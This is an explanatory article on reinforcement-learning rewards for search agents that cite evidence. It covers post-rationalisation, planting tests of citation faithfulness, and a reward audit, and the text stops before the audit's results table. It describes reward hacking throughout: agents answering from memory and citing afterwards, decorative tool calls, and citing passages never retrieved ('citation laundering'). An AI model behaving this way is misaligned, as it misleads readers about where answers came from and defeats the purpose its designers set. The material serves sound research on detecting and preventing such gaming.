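# Rewarding search agents for using evidence, not just citing it

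## Search agents, citations and reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by looking for information over several turns. It writes out some reasoning, sends a query to a search tool, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Many search agents also cite passages by attaching their identifiers to the answer or to intermediate steps. Since 2025, researchers have trained a number of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the answer is right and the output is well formed. An agent can get the full score by answering from memory and then attaching a passage that happens to agree, so some researchers now design rewards that depend on what the agent did with the text it retrieved.

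Without search, a language model can answer only from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A single retrieval is often not enough when a question depends on several linked facts. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that the second query may need a name that appears only in the first passage, so nobody can write that query in advance.

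### The agent loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the loop that later work reuses. Its prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, to write a search query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two other markers. When the model closes a query, a surrounding program pauses generation, runs the search, inserts the results into the text and lets the model continue. When the model closes an answer, the attempt ends. If the model closes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. The default budget is four actions, and each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One complete attempt, from the first thought to the final answer, is called a rollout.

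In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the question was in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. A model they had trained without search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent looked up the fragrance and read that it belonged to Britney Spears, then looked up her birthplace and read that it was McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on McComb, before answering. Jin and colleagues note that the second search had already supplied enough information, and they interpret the third as the agent verifying its conclusion. The agent may well have learned the answer from its sources, but the transcript would look much the same if it had already associated the perfume with Spears.

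Researchers still use this recipe. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) takes Search-R1 as the representative baseline for such agents, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a nearly identical prompt, again with a limit of four turns. Other systems give the agent more tools. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), it can search the web, open a page, or find a keyword within an open page.

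Search-R1's prompt does not ask for citations. For an agent to cite what its tools return, the program has to label the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives every returned item a unique identifier, whether it came from a web search, a browsed page, a local document collection or a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). From the second step onward, its agent must begin each stretch of reasoning by saying whether the last results helped and, if they did, listing the identifiers it relies on. Other designs require citations only in the final answer. In both cases the program logs which passages the agent received and which it cited, and every check on citations starts from that log.

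### Learning from rollouts

Reinforcement learning needs no example transcripts for the agent to imitate. *ReSearch* (2025), for instance, trained its agent without any supervised reasoning steps. The agent attempts a question, a reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable. The algorithm has to exclude the passages that the search tool inserted, since the model did not write them. In the Search-R1 paper, Jin and colleagues tested this exclusion on a model with seven billion parameters. Averaged over seven question sets, the model got 43.1% of answers exactly right with the exclusion and 34.3% without it.

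A raw score is hard to learn from, because a 1 on an easy question means less than a 1 on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model, handles this by comparing the model with itself. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts. Each gets a reward r, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

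A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then raises the probability of what the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. To keep the steps small, the method caps the credit for shifting a probability in a single update and penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

If five rollouts on one question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If all five had succeeded or all five had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The model therefore learns only from differences in reward within a group, and two rollouts in a group with equal rewards get the same advantage, even if they earned them in different ways.

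*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, Ma and colleagues used 8, and Jin and colleagues used 5 in their GRPO runs. Jin and colleagues' default was an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of taking the group's average. They found that GRPO converged faster but that its reward could collapse late in training, while PPO stayed stable.

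### The usual reward

Ma and colleagues write the common reward for search agents as

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

where R_format scores whether the output is well formed (markers properly closed, tool calls that the program can parse), R_answer scores whether the final answer is right, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2, say, a tidy rollout with a wrong answer earns 0.2 and a tidy rollout with the right answer earns 1. A reward that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward.

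Published systems follow this formula to varying degrees. Search-R1 has no format term, which effectively sets λ to zero; Jin and colleagues left it out because their model already kept to the structure. *ReSearch*, as Jayadas and colleagues describe it, gives partial credit for a partly right answer and a floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in valid format. Jayadas and colleagues trained a small model of 0.8 billion parameters under three such rewards, with three random seeds each, and the all-or-nothing reward did worst at every seed, even on all-or-nothing accuracy. They had expected the shape of the reward to matter because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, and a strict reward gives many answers in a group the same zero.

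The recipe improves answer accuracy. Search-R1's seven-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exactly right answers across the seven question sets, compared with 30.4% for ordinary RAG with the same search engine. But the reward R has no term for how the agent used the passages or whether its citations support its claims.

### Question sets and scores

Most experiments in this field use the same seven public question sets. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly need one fact each, those in HotpotQA and Bamboogle need two linked facts, and those in 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue need two to four. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals a reference answer word for word after light clean-up, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a judge score, a second language model compares the answer with the reference.

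Scores from exact match, F1 and a judge can differ a good deal for the same answer. For the fragrance question, the answer "McComb" would score 0 on exact match and about 0.67 on F1, and a judge could mark it right or wrong. When Ma and colleagues tested a Search-R1 model on Natural Questions, its answers scored 45.4 on F1 and 60.0 with the judge. Gains on different scores are therefore not directly comparable, and none of the three scores takes citations into account.

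### Four things a citation can be

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that a reader who follows it should find where the sentence came from. A citation can keep that promise to different degrees, depending on whether the cited passage exists in the collection, whether it reached the agent, whether it supports the claim, and whether the agent used it.

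A program needs only one lookup to check that a cited document exists, because it can search for the identifier in the list of all identifiers in the collection. Readers can often do this check themselves. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, regard references to nonexistent documents as relatively easy to spot.

Checking whether an agent retrieved a source it cites requires the log of that particular rollout. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of loopholes in search-agent rewards, distinguishes the identifiers in the whole collection, those the tools returned to the agent, and those the agent cited. An agent can cite a document that is in the collection but that its tools never returned. The check, called proof of retrieval, takes little compute and is exact, because the program writes the log and the agent cannot edit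 it. However, it does not involve reading the passage, and Liu and colleagues stress that it does not establish that the passage supports the claim.

Checking whether a cited passage supports a claim requires reading the passage. Researchers usually give this job to a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, or to a judge model. Both make mistakes, and the exact claim can be hard to identify. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about penguins in which the citation is attached to the single word "tallest". The checker has to reconstruct the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world, before comparing it with the passage.

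Use is causal. An agent has used a passage if its reasoning or answer would have changed had the passage said something else, or had the agent not seen it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking a model for Germany's capital. The model may read a document stating that the capital is Berlin and cite it, or it may already know the answer, look for a document that agrees, and cite the same one. The two outputs are identical, so inspecting the answer and its citation cannot distinguish the two cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further and argues that use cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation. Most current rewards are instead based on the agent's behaviour. Researchers change or hide the evidence, measure how far the behaviour shifts, and take the shift as a sign of use.

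Use implies retrieval, because an agent can only use a passage that it received, and retrieval implies existence, because the tools can only return passages that are in the collection. The reverse implications do not hold. Support is not part of this sequence. A passage can support a claim without ever having reached the agent, so a support check is normally added to a retrieval check and does not replace it. Use does not guarantee support either, because an agent can draw on a passage and then write something that the passage does not contain. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

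### Three rollouts

An invented example illustrates the differences. The question is which town the designer of the Varrow Bridge was born in. Answering it takes two passages from the collection. P2, about the bridge, names its designer, Edith Marlow, and P7, a short biography, gives her birthplace as Kelby. Three rollouts all answer "Kelby" and are well formed.

In rollout A, the agent searches for the bridge, reads the name Marlow in P2, searches for Marlow, reads P7 and answers, citing P2 and P7. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, would call this evidence-driven reasoning, because what the agent read determined what it did next.

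In rollout B, the model first recalls that Marlow designed the bridge and came from Kelby. It then runs two searches to confirm this, receives P2 and P7, and cites both. Guo and colleagues call this prior-driven reasoning. Wallat and colleagues would call the citations post-rationalised, and Ma and colleagues class high-reward behaviour of this type as tool-call hacking.

Rollout C also searches and answers "Kelby", but it cites P9, a real passage in the collection that none of its searches returned. Liu and colleagues call this citation laundering.

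| | Citation exists | Agent retrieved it | It supports the claim | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rollout B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rollout C | yes | no | depends on the text of P9 | no |

We know the last column only because we invented the example. In a real log, rollouts A and B might differ by only a few words of early reasoning, and a model that had the answer in memory might not write it down before searching.

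The usual reward scores the three rollouts equally. Each has R_format = 1 and R_answer = 1, so R = 1 for any λ. If A, B and C are in one GRPO group with two rollouts that answer wrongly, all three receive the same positive advantage. The update then reinforces recalling the answer first and citing a passage that was never retrieved, as well as reading the evidence.

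## How agents come to cite evidence they did not use

The usual reward is the same for rollout A, which found "Kelby" by reading, and rollout B, which recalled the answer and then searched to confirm it. But GRPO reinforces whichever habit succeeds more often within a group. Suppose the model half remembers the answer to a question and produces ten tidy rollouts. Five read before concluding, and three of those end in the right answer. The other five answer from memory and then search to confirm, and four of those are right. With λ at 0.2, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.2, so the group mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation about 0.37. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. The reading rollouts then average −0.22 and the remembering rollouts +0.22, so the update makes the model more likely to answer from memory.

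When the model can't answer a question from memory, rollouts that rely on memory fail and the update favours those that read the evidence. Outcome rewards therefore encourage evidence use, but only on such questions, and how common they are depends on the dataset. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces baseline scores from the Search-R1 experiments. On TriviaQA, the seven-billion-parameter model answered 40.8% of questions exactly right without search, and Search-R1 answered 63.8%, so memory could account for more than half of the agent's right answers. On MuSiQue, where questions need several linked facts, the scores were 3.1% and 19.6%, so memory can explain a much smaller share.

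Ma and colleagues argue that retrieval is more prone to this problem than other tools. When an agent runs code, the result usually goes straight into the answer, and a failure shows up as a wrong value or an error message. If an agent writes a program to add up four thousand invoices and reports the total, the total almost certainly came from the program, because the model had no other way to get it. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the agent's interpretation of it, and the answer is often a short fact that the model could have known anyway. The difference is one of degree, because a model could also call a calculator for 12 × 12 and ignore the result. But in question answering, it is often unclear whether the model used the passage it retrieved, and the log of tool calls does not show this.

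### Planting words in the wrong passage

In December 2024 Wallat and colleagues, who coined the term post-rationalisation, published an experiment designed to detect it. They hypothesise that a post-rationalising model searches the documents for support "in some shallow way", for instance by matching words. If a model picks its citations by matching words, copying those words into a different document should sometimes move the citation there, which researchers can test without examining the model's internal computation.

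They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to give answers grounded in documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, and for each one the model received five short passages from Wikipedia. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered each question and attached citations to parts of its answer.
2. The researchers took a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement.
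3. The model answered the question again, with the forged document among its inputs.
4. The researchers counted how often the model now cited the forgery for the same statement.

A typical planted statement was "Emperor penguin", which supports nothing on its own at the end of an unrelated text. When the researchers planted a statement in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

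Wallat and colleagues reason that if adding irrelevant text doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change a faithful citation either. By that standard, many of Command R+'s citations were unfaithful. The gap between 12% for random documents and 57% for relevant ones also suggests that word matching is only part of the mechanism, since a model that only matched words would have cited both about equally often. The planted words seem to work mainly when the document already looks like a plausible source.

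The 57% is the rate at which a citation moved after a decoy was planted, not the share of citations that are unfaithful in ordinary use. It is easy to misread partly because the paper's abstract describes it as a share of citations. The second answer also often differed from the first, and the researchers could find the original statement again in only 63% to 70% of cases. For the random documents, that left 936 of the 1,344 questions as the denominator.

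The planting test also detects unreliable choice of citations, but concluding from it that "the model answered first" is an inference. A model could take its answer from the right passage and then cite the wrong one because the words match. The test would flag that citation even though the answer did not come from memory. Wallat and colleagues say that their test assumes the inserted text leaves the model's internal process unchanged, and that checking this would require looking inside the model. They also call their empirical analysis limited, since it covers one model and one question set, and they ask for better control conditions.

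### A control, and three trained agents

In September 2026 Khan and Bhuyan supplied a control. Their complaint is that the earlier experiment reported how often the model cited the forged passage and did not report how often it would have cited that passage anyway. They subtract the two:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model with seven billion parameters who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger article in place and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

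The control matters more for some planted passages than for others. If the passage was already in the input but the answer did not cite it, removing the four words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it would then reproduce its original answer. The control rate is therefore zero, and the raw rate needs no correction. For a passage borrowed from another question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, and they found 17 citations in 7,625 records, or 0.2%.

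If the answer already cites the passage for some other sentence, however, counting citations anywhere in the answer gives a control rate of 100%. The raw rates for the untrained model ran from 79% to 90%, which would suggest widespread post-rationalisation, but subtracting the control rate made them negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, they found a positive effect of 11 to 20 points, although only one question set had enough data for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so this correction does not cancel their 55%. But they ran no control, so it is unknown how much of the 55% would remain after subtracting a control rate.

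Khan and Bhuyan also drop the filter on whether the planted words reappear in the second answer. Even with nothing planted, the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them in its first answer. Reappearance therefore does not show that planting the words had any effect.

This version of the test measures whether training a search agent on answer rewards improves its citations. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other groups trained from it. Search-R1 and ReSearch learned from rewards for correct answers, and R-Search also received rewards for steps along its search. All four models start from the same weights, so any difference between an agent and the original model must come from the additional training.

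Every model received the same five passages per question and the same prompt, which told it to use only those passages, to end each sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. Khan and Bhuyan drew about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. The planted span was always the claim's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters, and the main test planted it in a passage the answer had not cited.

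The table gives the base model's rate on that main test, then each agent's difference from it in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative difference would mean that training had made citations more faithful.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371, 14.0% (10.4 to 17.8) | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
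| QAMPARI | 29 of 319, 9.1% (6.2 to 12.0) | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433, 14.8% (11.8 to 18.2) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864, 2.9% (1.8 to 3.9) | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate at roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but adding QAMPARI gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is several times lower for every model, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell whether this is due to the web text or the longer answers. They conclude that nobody should quote a rate from one question set as a property of a model.

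Search-R1 and ReSearch show no pattern, and all eight of their intervals include zero. R-Search has a higher rate than the base model on all four question sets, and on RAGTruth the difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Khan and Bhuyan are cautious about this result because the difference is not significant when they plant the words in a foreign passage or count citations more loosely.

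This null result can only rule out effects large enough for the experiment to detect. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, the base rate of unfaithful citations is 14%, so a seven-point drop would have halved it. The experiment makes a halving unlikely but does not rule out a drop of a fifth. On RAGTruth, the base rate is under 3%, so a seven-point drop was impossible, though the larger sample gives much narrower intervals.

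The test conditions were also unlike the agents' training. Khan and Bhuyan switched off searching to hold the evidence constant, so agents that had learned to search over several turns had to answer once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items and 52% of the QAMPARI items, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. The researchers also discarded any answer that broke the one-citation rule. The remaining claims are therefore a different filtered sample for each model, which could hide a difference in either direction. It is still unknown whether outcome-trained agents cite more faithfully when they run their own searches.

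Khan and Bhuyan list other weaknesses. They had no comparison model that received ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so they cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of further training in general. Search-R1 had been trained on Natural Questions. The planted words always came at the end of the passage, and that position alone might make a citation more likely. After planting, the passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample of flagged cases by hand to see how often this explains the citation.

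Even so, the base model cited planted passages before anyone had trained it to search, so reinforcement learning on answers did not create the habit. Apart from the drift in R-Search, these results give little support to the claim that answer rewards teach agents to misattribute. They fit better with the weaker claim that the reward puts no pressure on citations and agents keep the habits they started with.

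### Reasoning that passes over the results

The planting test concerns the last step, in which a model attaches a source to a sentence. Xu and colleagues looked at the steps in between. Their paper introduces VERITAS, a training method whose rewards belong to a later section, but it begins with a diagnosis of existing agents. They define three measures, each comparing neighbouring blocks of text in a rollout:

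- *Think-search faithfulness* is high when each search query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- *Information-think faithfulness* is high when the reasoning after a search uses what the search returned.
- *Think-answer faithfulness* is high when the last block of reasoning supports the final answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge for the first two measures. For think-answer faithfulness, the main score was a text match that checked whether the answer appeared in the last block of reasoning. The table gives the share of cases that passed and the share of exactly right answers. It includes a variant of Search-R1 that its developers trained with an added format reward.

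| Agent and question set | Right answers | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| Search-R1 with format reward, Natural Questions | 48.8% | 90.6% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
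| Search-R1 with format reward, HotpotQA | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch usually searched for what their reasoning called for, but their reasoning used the results in only about 56% to 71% of cases. Accuracy was a poor guide to how well an agent did either. DeSA, another agent in the comparison, answered 46.8% of Natural Questions correctly, almost as many as Search-R1, but its information-think score was 25.5%.

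The format variant is the most informative row because the usual reward R includes a format term. Adding that term left accuracy about the same or slightly higher, but information-think faithfulness fell by more than half. Xu and colleagues read this variant's transcripts and found that the agent often went straight from the retrieved passages to its next query without commenting on them. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer at once, which explains the very low think-answer scores.

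These scores depend on how they are measured. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 scored 80.8% for think-answer faithfulness with the text match, but 58.3% with a text-implication classifier that Xu and colleagues also tried. Xu and colleagues prefer the text match because the classifier often rejected short answers that the reasoning plainly supported. Switching methods changes the score by more than the gap between Search-R1 and ReSearch.

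A low information-think score also does not prove that the agent ignored the passages, because a language model can use text in its input without writing about it. The format variant got as many answers right as the original, but the measure cannot show whether it read the passages silently or answered from memory. The measure detects agents that write nothing about their results, but it can also give a high score to an agent that settled on its answer before searching. For example, Rollout B's reasoning could say that P7 confirms Marlow's birthplace as Kelby, and a judge who compared that sentence with P7 would find it well grounded.

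### Tool-call hacking and prior-driven reasoning

Ma and colleagues use the term "tool-call hacking" for the behaviour that the reward allows. They define it as a form of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The agent gets high training reward by making correctly formatted tool calls and giving right answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools returned. They describe two ways this appears. In one, the agent's choice of tools collapses to a narrow or repetitive pattern. For example, an agent they trained with several tools came to rely almost entirely on web search. In the other, meaningful changes to the tool results produce no corresponding change in the reasoning or the answer.

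Ma and colleagues used an extreme intervention to show how an agent's reasoning can be disconnected from its tool results. They replaced everything inside a tool's response with the single word "content" and kept the surrounding structure. DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and answer rewards, wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. The agent they had trained with their own rewards marked the result as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool. They report seeing this contrast consistently, but they give one example and no count, so we know that the failure occurs but not how often.

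Choosing a narrow range of tools and ignoring their results are less closely connected than the definition suggests. An agent that uses only web search may read every result carefully, and an agent that spreads its calls evenly over four tools may ignore all the results. A narrow choice of tools is a reason to look more closely, but only an intervention on the results gives direct evidence about the causal claim in the definition.

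Guo and colleagues describe prior-driven reasoning, in which the agent forms its conclusion from internal knowledge and uses retrieval mainly to confirm it, exposing it to confirmation bias. They blame the outcome reward. They also criticise rewards that credit intermediate steps for bringing the agent closer to the right answer, because correctly recalling information from memory also brings it closer.

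To measure the behaviour, they give a judge model the question, the supporting passages, the rollout and the answer, and ask it to classify the rollout. A rollout is evidence-driven if the agent used the retrieved information to "verify, revise, or construct the answer", and prior-driven if the evidence "only confirms an existing hypothesis" or has little influence. An agent that recalls an answer, checks it with a willingness to change it, and finds that the evidence agrees fits both descriptions. A judge could reasonably classify its rollout either way, because the classification depends on what the agent would have done if the passage had disagreed, which the transcript does not show.

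Tool-call hacking, prior-driven reasoning and post-rationalisation overlap in rollout B but come apart in other cases:

- Post-rationalisation is a fault in a citation. An agent whose prompt never asks for citations, such as Search-R1 in its original form, cannot post-rationalise but can still reason from its prior. The untrained base model in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment moved its citations with no reward involved, so there was no reward for it to hack.
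- Prior-driven reasoning concerns the order and source of the agent's conclusions. It can end in a wrong answer. An agent that misremembers the birthplace and stops at the first passage that seems to agree is reasoning from its prior, but it earns little reward.
- Tool-call hacking concerns what training has reinforced. It requires a high reward, and it also covers agents that ignore their results without having any firm prior belief, for instance because they have learned that a fixed routine of calls does no harm.

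If a model in the planting experiments took Heath Ledger's name from the Ledger article and then cited the cartoon, its reasoning was evidence-driven but its citation was unfaithful. A reward may therefore improve an agent's reasoning without improving its citations, or vice versa.

### What a reader loses

When an agent gives a single true answer and cites a passage that supports it, a reader who checks the citation loses very little if the agent did not use that passage to reach the answer. In rollout B, the reader opens P7, finds Kelby named as Marlow's birthplace, and has good grounds to believe the answer. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date looks up a reference for it before publishing, and nobody objects. Searching also helps when an agent drops a mistaken memory because it cannot find a passage to support it.

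An agent that looks for support for an answer it already has chooses passages that agree with that answer. Suppose it remembers a town's mayor from its training data, and she left office last year. Its search returns an old page that names her and a recent page that names her successor. It cites the old page. The page exists, the agent retrieved it, and it supports the claim, so a reader who checks the citation will accept a wrong answer. If the agent had read both pages before settling on an answer, it could have noticed the conflict.

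Readers also use citations to decide how far to trust answers they do not check. Someone who checks ten citations and finds them all sound will probably trust the eleventh. This is reasonable if the agent reads its sources, but with an agent like B, the ten sound citations mostly show that the model knew those ten facts. They are weak evidence of how reliable it is on obscure or recent facts, and Guo and colleagues point out that a model's memory is most likely to be uncertain or invented when facts are rare. Wallat and colleagues note that documents in law and medicine are complex enough that a reader may struggle to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Such a reader depends more heavily on the citation being an accurate record of how the agent reached its answer.

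Readers who check a citation can also be misled. In the Joker case, Khan and Bhuyan imagine a reader who opens the cited passage and is reassured to find the wording of the claim there, although the passage is about a cartoon. A more careful reader would notice the mismatch because the planted words were crude, but real collections contain many passages that mention the right name in the wrong context. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a document about Berlin's nightlife cited for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

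Finally, the people who maintain the documents lose control over the answers. A company that corrects its refund policy in the collection expects its search agent to give the new rule, but an agent that answers from memory and cites afterwards may keep giving the old one as long as it can find a passage that still agrees with it.

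## Checking that a cited passage was retrieved

Checking that a cited passage was retrieved takes little enough compute to run at every step of a rollout, and Ma and colleagues built this check into their agent's reasoning. Liu and colleagues later found that such a check can stop working when it is one of many terms in a reward, even if it makes no mistakes.

### A verdict and a list of identifiers

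After each tool call, Ma and colleagues' agent fills in two fields. One holds its verdict on the results, "yes" or "no", and the other holds the identifiers of the passages it relies on, or "null" if none helped.

The program then checks three things at each step:

- The fields parse, meaning that the markers are in place and closed.
- The verdict and the citations agree. A "yes" needs at least one identifier, and a "no" needs "null".
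- Every cited identifier is in the list that the tool returned.

A step earns +1 if all three hold and −1 if any of them fails. For a rollout with T steps, the cite reward is the average over the steps that follow a tool call:

R_cite = (sum of the step scores from step 2 to step T) / (T − 1)

If the agent answers without calling a tool, T is 1 and the cite reward, R_cite, is zero. In a well-formed rollout, R_cite makes up a third of the total reward. The rest comes from a score for the answer and a test in which the program alters the evidence.

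Rollout B earns a cite reward of 1 even though it recalled "Kelby" before searching. It writes "yes" and P2 after its first search, and "yes" and P7 after its second. Both identifiers are in the returned lists, so each step earns +1. Rollout A would write the same fields and earn the same reward. If rollout C correctly names P2 after one search but incorrectly names P9 after the other, its steps earn +1 and −1, and its cite reward is 0.

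The rule also gives +1 to a step with "no" and "null", as it should, because an agent must be able to report honestly that a search found nothing. But it gives the same reward to an agent that dismisses the results without considering them. An agent that answers from memory gets a cite reward of 0, but it gets 1 if it first runs a pointless search and rejects the results. On its own, the cite reward therefore encourages decorative tool calls, the behaviour that Ma and colleagues set out to remove. The other parts of their reward have to make up for this.

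The agent also doesn't learn the protocol from this reward alone. Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it on rollouts from GPT-5, a stronger model, using only those in which every step passed the same three checks. The agent has therefore seen many well-formed citations before the cite reward applies, so the reward probably does more to maintain this behavior than to teach it.

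### Invented sources

The identifier check also fails citations to sources that do not exist, which deployed systems do produce. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems from 2025 cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it no longer worked and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had never saved a copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages that went offline before they were saved.

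The two deep research agents in the sample, which search over many steps and write long reports, had a pooled rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models that search once. Google's agent accounts for that gap, with a rate of 13.3% across its 11,309 addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight single-search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing addresses it visited, which would be a form of proof of retrieval, but they could not confirm this without access to the system.

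Companies seldom publish their agents' logs, so outsiders have a much harder time observing citation laundering, the fault in rollout C, than invention. Researchers who train their own agents have the logs.

### Testing a reward before training on it

In HERALD, published in August 2026, Liu and colleagues audit the reward itself, without a training run. They edit each logged rollout to break a specific rule and compute the reward before and after the edit. If the edited rollout scores at least as high as the original, the reward gives an agent no reason to follow the rule.

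The reward they audit, R₀, is a sum of seven terms:

R₀ = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| a | Quality of the final answer |
| g | Grounding, or how well the cited evidence backs the answer |
| c | Whether the output meets its format constraints |
| t | Cost of the tool calls |
| v | Number of invalid actions |
| h | Share of seven warning flags that the rollout sets off |
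| ℓ | Length |

The seven flags that make up h include searching too little, citing a passage that was not retrieved, citing a nonexistent passage, citing a passage that the dataset's annotators did not mark as support, and repeating a query. R₀ therefore already penalizes citing a passage the agent never retrieved, but only by 0.55 / 7, or about 0.079, because each flag is a seventh of h. By comparison, full marks for grounding add 1.05.

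Liu and colleagues define three detectors that need only the log and the list of identifiers in the collection:

- U fires if the agent gave an answer without searching.
- L fires if the agent cited a real passage that its tools never returned.
- F fires if the agent cited an identifier that is not in the collection.

A designer can add any of U, L and F to R₀ as a separate penalty, with weights of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0 respectively. Adding L strengthens a check that R₀ already has.

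Three kinds of edits to the logs test the detectors. The first deletes every search and its results but leaves the answer and citations unchanged. The second replaces a citation with an invented identifier. The third, the laundering edit, replaces a citation with a real passage that the agent never retrieved. To choose that passage, the program ranks passages in the collection by how many words they share with the question and the agent's answer, and keeps up to eight candidates.

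The audit picks from these candidates in two ways. The label-free attacker takes the top-ranked passage without seeing the correct answer or the annotators' choice of supporting passages. The worst-case attacker tries all eight and keeps the one with the highest reward, which indirectly uses the correct answers because the reward is computed from them. An agent in training falls between the two because it cannot look up the correct answers but learns over thousands of rollouts which kinds of citation earn more reward.

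An edit succeeds if the edited rollout's reward is at least as high as the original's. Counting ties makes sense because GRPO does not favour the honest rollout when two rewards are equal. Liu and colleagues also count an edit only if it switches on the intended detectors and leaves the others unchanged. Without this condition, a rollout that already broke the rule could make the reward look robust.

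### What the audit found

The logged rollouts came from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 600 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All three edits met the conditions for 593 of the questions.

Under a reward that scores only the answer, every edit succeeded every time, because none of them changes the answer. Adding a penalty for tool use let the deletion edit earn more than the original, because it skipped the searches. R₀ did much better. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column gives the average change in reward from the worst-case laundering edit.

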